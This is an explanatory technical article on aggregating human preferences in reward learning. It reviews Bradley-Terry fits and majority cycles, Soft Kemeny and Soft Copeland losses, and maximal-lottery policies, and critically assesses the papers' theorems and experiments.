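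In the example with both features, δ = 1/6 gives a lower bound of 0.012 on the excess loss. The true excess loss is 0.038, averaged over random draws that sometimes pick the same response twice.

The theorem assumes that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. It also covers only reward models whose predictions are no more lopsided than p̃ on any pair. Ordinary training can violate this restriction, which the paper calls mild. If one voter ranks the options acb and another bac, they split evenly on a and b, but the fit with free scores predicts that a beats b 68 percent of the time. When finer features change p̃, the restriction can also exclude scores it previously allowed, so the argument that the total cannot rise doesn't apply within this restricted class.

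Showing how the floor changes requires a further assumption, that features which separate two pairs of responses still separate them as dimensions are added. Even then, only a lower bound on C is sure to rise, and C itself may fall. The lower bound is the weighted probability of cycles in p with majorities of at least 1/2 + 2δ, minus 3e/δ². The subtracted term is usually large. At most a quarter of random triples can form a cycle, no weight exceeds 1/4, and the majorities in a cycle can't all exceed 2/3 when each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model. With these limits, the bound is positive only if the root mean square difference between p̃ and p is already within about 1.2 percentage points.

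### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports experiments on synthetic preferences and three collections of human judgments: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types), and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations). The researchers converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and used two pretrained sentence encoders to produce the features. For each number of feature dimensions, they grouped items with identical features, fitted one Bradley-Terry score per group, and calculated both terms of the decomposition.

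As dimensions were added, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, on both the human and the synthetic data. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If each set of features contains the previous one, the total cannot rise when the scores are fully fitted, so an increase at higher dimensions suggests that gradient descent stopped short of the minimum or that the features were not nested. The increase for DPO has a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group, so the policy never adapted to the features.

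A growing loss of agreement doesn't prove that the human data contain majority cycles. If 60 percent of people rank three jokes abc and 40 percent rank them cba, every pair splits 60 to 40 and the majority ordering is abc. A Bradley-Terry model still can't match these shares, because the score gap between a and c has to equal the sum of the gaps from a to b and from b to c.

The paper also reports a test on synthetic data that alternated between fitting the reward model and making higher-scoring responses more common. The total excess loss grew over the ten rounds. This process settles only when the reward model gives all the remaining responses the same score.

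### Losses that imitate Kemeny and Copeland

Changing the loss can't remove the conflict between the three axioms, but it can change which other properties the ordering has. *Differential Voting* proposes two losses for this purpose. Let Δ be the lead of the preferred response over the rejected one. Soft Kemeny uses

1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ))

For small τ, each term is close to 0 when the model agrees with a label and close to 1 when it doesn't, so the sum approximates the number of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimizes. The paper proves that as τ approaches zero, any limit of the best-fitting models ranks responses as Kemeny's rule would if it could choose only among rankings the model can produce.

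With free scores, the limiting rule is Kemeny's rule, so it satisfies Pareto efficiency and anonymity. It also satisfies Young's local independence, although the paper's table of axioms marks it as violated. With linear scores, the limiting rule can violate Pareto efficiency, as the linear version of Kemeny's rule does.

Soft Kemeny also makes training harder. The loss is not convex, and its gradient is small when the model is confidently wrong. If the model scores the rejected response 5τ above the preferred one, the gradient is about 3 percent of its maximum, whereas the Bradley-Terry gradient is close to its maximum. The theorem concerns the best-fitting model and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

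Soft Copeland uses

−tanh(β(1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)) − 1/2)) + ½λΔ²

The first part of the loss levels off once a response is clearly ahead, so the size of a win matters less. The second keeps the scores finite. The paper proves that, for any pair considered alone, minimizing the loss gives the higher score to the response most voters prefer, which is also true of the Bradley-Terry loss. It also proves that, in the limit, counting each response's wins under the learned scores gives a Copeland count. But these wins come from comparing the model's own scores, and the proof does not show whether those scores agree with the voters' Copeland scores.

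Soft Copeland does not follow Copeland's rule in either limit. When β is large and λ is close to zero, only the sign of each lead matters, and minimizing the loss again means minimizing disagreements, as in Kemeny's rule. When λ is large, all leads are small, the first part of the loss is nearly proportional to Δ, and the scores follow the Borda count. Take the earlier profile in which three voters hold abcd, two bcda and two cdab. Copeland's rule ties b and c at the top with two majority wins each and ties a and d below them. Soft Copeland returns abcd in the first limit and cbad in the second. With free scores it is anonymous and Pareto efficient throughout, because swapping two scores that reverse a unanimous preference always lowers the loss. A developer who wants Copeland's rule can replace each pair's labels with one label for the majority's choice, as Xiao and colleagues propose. An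 and Du warn that soft constraints "may fail silently", and a loss named after a voting rule can likewise fail to implement that rule without any visible sign.

The evidence for both losses comes from simulations with five, seven or nine alternatives, each with its own freely adjustable score, and no experiment used text or human labels. Soft Kemeny came closer to Kemeny's ordering than the Bradley-Terry loss did, and Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable. Finding that winner is weak evidence of which rule a loss follows, because Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both choose any alternative that beats all others.

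### Random policies instead of a single ordering

A language model also doesn't need an ordering of responses, only a probability for each one. It can use the mixture that Brandl and Brandt's rule selects, called a maximal lottery, which no other mixture beats. For three responses in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. In the example from Procaccia and colleagues, this gives a and c 42.5 percent each and b 15 percent. If the data include a second copy of c, the copies share c's 42.5 percent, and a and b keep their probabilities.

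The rule compares single responses by pairwise majority vote, which satisfies Pareto efficiency, independence and anonymity but can produce cycles. A response that everyone ranks below some other response gets probability zero, because moving its probability to the better response would beat the original lottery. The probabilities are not independent of other responses. Without c, a would get 100 percent and b would get zero.

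To train such a policy, a developer needs a model that predicts which of two responses wins instead of scoring each separately. *Differential Voting* cites Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025), who connect alignment with maximal lotteries, and Rémi Munos and colleagues (2024), who treat alignment as finding the equilibrium of a game between policies. The paper leaves probabilistic rules to future work, so its simulations provide no evidence about them.

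The two approaches can lead to very different language models. Suppose pooled preferences over three responses form a cycle of 2 to 1 majorities, and the language model initially gives the responses probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. A reward model with free scores rates them equally, so training on those scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Users who ask the same question will then often get different answers, and whichever answer a user gets, two-thirds of the annotators would have preferred a particular other one.
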